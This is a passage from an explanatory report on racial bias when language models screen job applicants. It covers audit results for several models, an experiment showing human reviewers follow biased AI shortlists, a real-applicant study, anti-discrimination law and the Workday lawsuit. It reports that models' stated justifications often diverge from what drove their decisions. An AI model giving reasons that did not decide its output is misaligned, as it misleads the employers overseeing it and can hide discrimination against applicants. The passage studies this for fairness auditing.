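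How often models mention race varies greatly. Grok brought up one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses, for example by noting that a candidate called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. GPT-4.1 mentioned the same detail in 6%. Yet the two models' preferences were about equally strong in the tests where they seldom cited race. In loan decisions, Grok would note an applicant's background and then dismiss it as irrelevant, but the background may still have affected the decision.

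Both studies suggest that an employer cannot rule out bias in a model by reading the reasons it gives. A stated reason can be true of the resume without having decided the case, as with Todd Baker's lack of technology company experience. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found that models' hiring decisions often diverged from their justifications. Comparing the model's decisions on matched applications is more reliable because it does not depend on the model's stated reasons.

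### When a person makes the final choice

Many employers have a person review a model's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this corrects bias, using 528 people recruited online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four had similar qualifications, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

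Participants completed the first task without help, then saw simulated AI recommendations in the next three. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of embedding models and made the extreme bias total. These are the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Chance of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
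| Recommended only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

People followed the AI's recommendations whether these favoured white candidates or the other group. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group.

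Professional recruiters with more time might do better. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants who followed the advice weren't choosing a weaker candidate. But the biases in this experiment were far more obvious than a gap of a few points in a chat model. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time is unlikely to notice a gap that small, so it could affect the final decision despite human review.

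### Real applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applicant-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers removed names and other personal information, had each model score every applicant, and counted a score at or above that model's median as a selection. They then compared selection rates by applicants' self-reported race.

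| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Native American | 59.3% | 46.2% |

Across the nine models, the lowest adverse impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and eight models fell below the four-fifths threshold. For the two models in the table, this mostly reflects the gap between Asian and Native American applicants. The gap between Black and white applicants was only about three points, in favour of white applicants.

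This does not contradict the audits in which models favoured Black names. Real applicants, unlike those in the audits, are not matched on qualifications, so a model could favour Black names and still select a smaller share of Black applicants than of other applicants. Removing the names may also have removed the advantage that a Black name brings.

Anzenberg and colleagues blame bias in the models, but their comparison cannot show that this is the cause. They all work for Eightfold, whose hiring product had the best results, with a racial ratio of 0.957 and the highest accuracy. They measured accuracy by whether the employer had advanced or hired the applicant, so a product that reproduced the employers' prejudices would have scored well on accuracy.

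### What could reconcile the results

Short prompts have mostly produced small gaps. Gao and colleagues found gaps of about three points or less in models released since 2024, Vohra and Ravikiran found almost none in five newer models, and Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names in four models. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps, but these grew when they added details about the employer.

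Gemini 2.5 Flash allows the clearest comparison because two of these studies tested it. It favoured Black candidates by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' audit and by 8.4 points in the test with Meta's description. It accepted 40% of candidates in the first and 49% in the second, so a different share of borderline candidates cannot explain much of the difference. The company's name alone cannot explain much of it either, because Gao and colleagues also gave the model a real firm, job title and location. The remaining possible causes are the text about company culture, the anti-bias instructions, the longer resumes and the pronouns.

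Later training could also have made newer models less sensitive to a company description. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, all more recent than the ones Karvonen and Marks tested, but used prompts too short to show whether this happened.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the newest models full resumes and detailed job descriptions, which Karvonen and Marks left out, then adding the company text, the anti-bias instruction and the top-10% rule one at a time and in combination. If the company text alone produced a large gap, short audits would be leaving out a cause of bias that employers' prompts often contain. If the gap appeared only with the anti-bias instruction, that instruction would be causing it. If no gap appeared, the models have probably changed.

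For now, short tests seem to predict fairly well which group recent models favour in matched comparisons, but not how strongly. They may also be of little use for predicting bias at other stages of hiring. Keita and colleagues found that, given the same resumes, models consistently estimated higher salaries for men but recommended management jobs to them only slightly more often.

### The law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a federal law, bans employers from favouring applicants of any race. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim. An employer can also be liable for a neutral practice that screens out one racial group disproportionately, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.

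New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public, according to *BiasLab* (2026). Compliance appears to be low. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which 5% of 391 covered employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8.

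With Meta's description, Claude Sonnet 4 would have met that threshold too, since it accepted 63% of white candidates and 72% of Black ones, a ratio of 0.88. Overall figures can hide differences between kinds of job, as with Pymetrics' recommendations. At Barcelona's public employment agency, women made up similar shares of registered job seekers (51.5%) and of those hired (49.8%), but *Applied and Filtered* found that for full-time jobs, one gender's shortlisting rate was 76% of the other's.

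Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. Wilson and colleagues cite the act among the rules and guidance that favour keeping a person involved in decisions, but their experiment suggests that human involvement will not be enough if the person simply follows the model.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply, a claim the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May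 Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the claims, which lets the case continue but does not decide whether the software discriminated.
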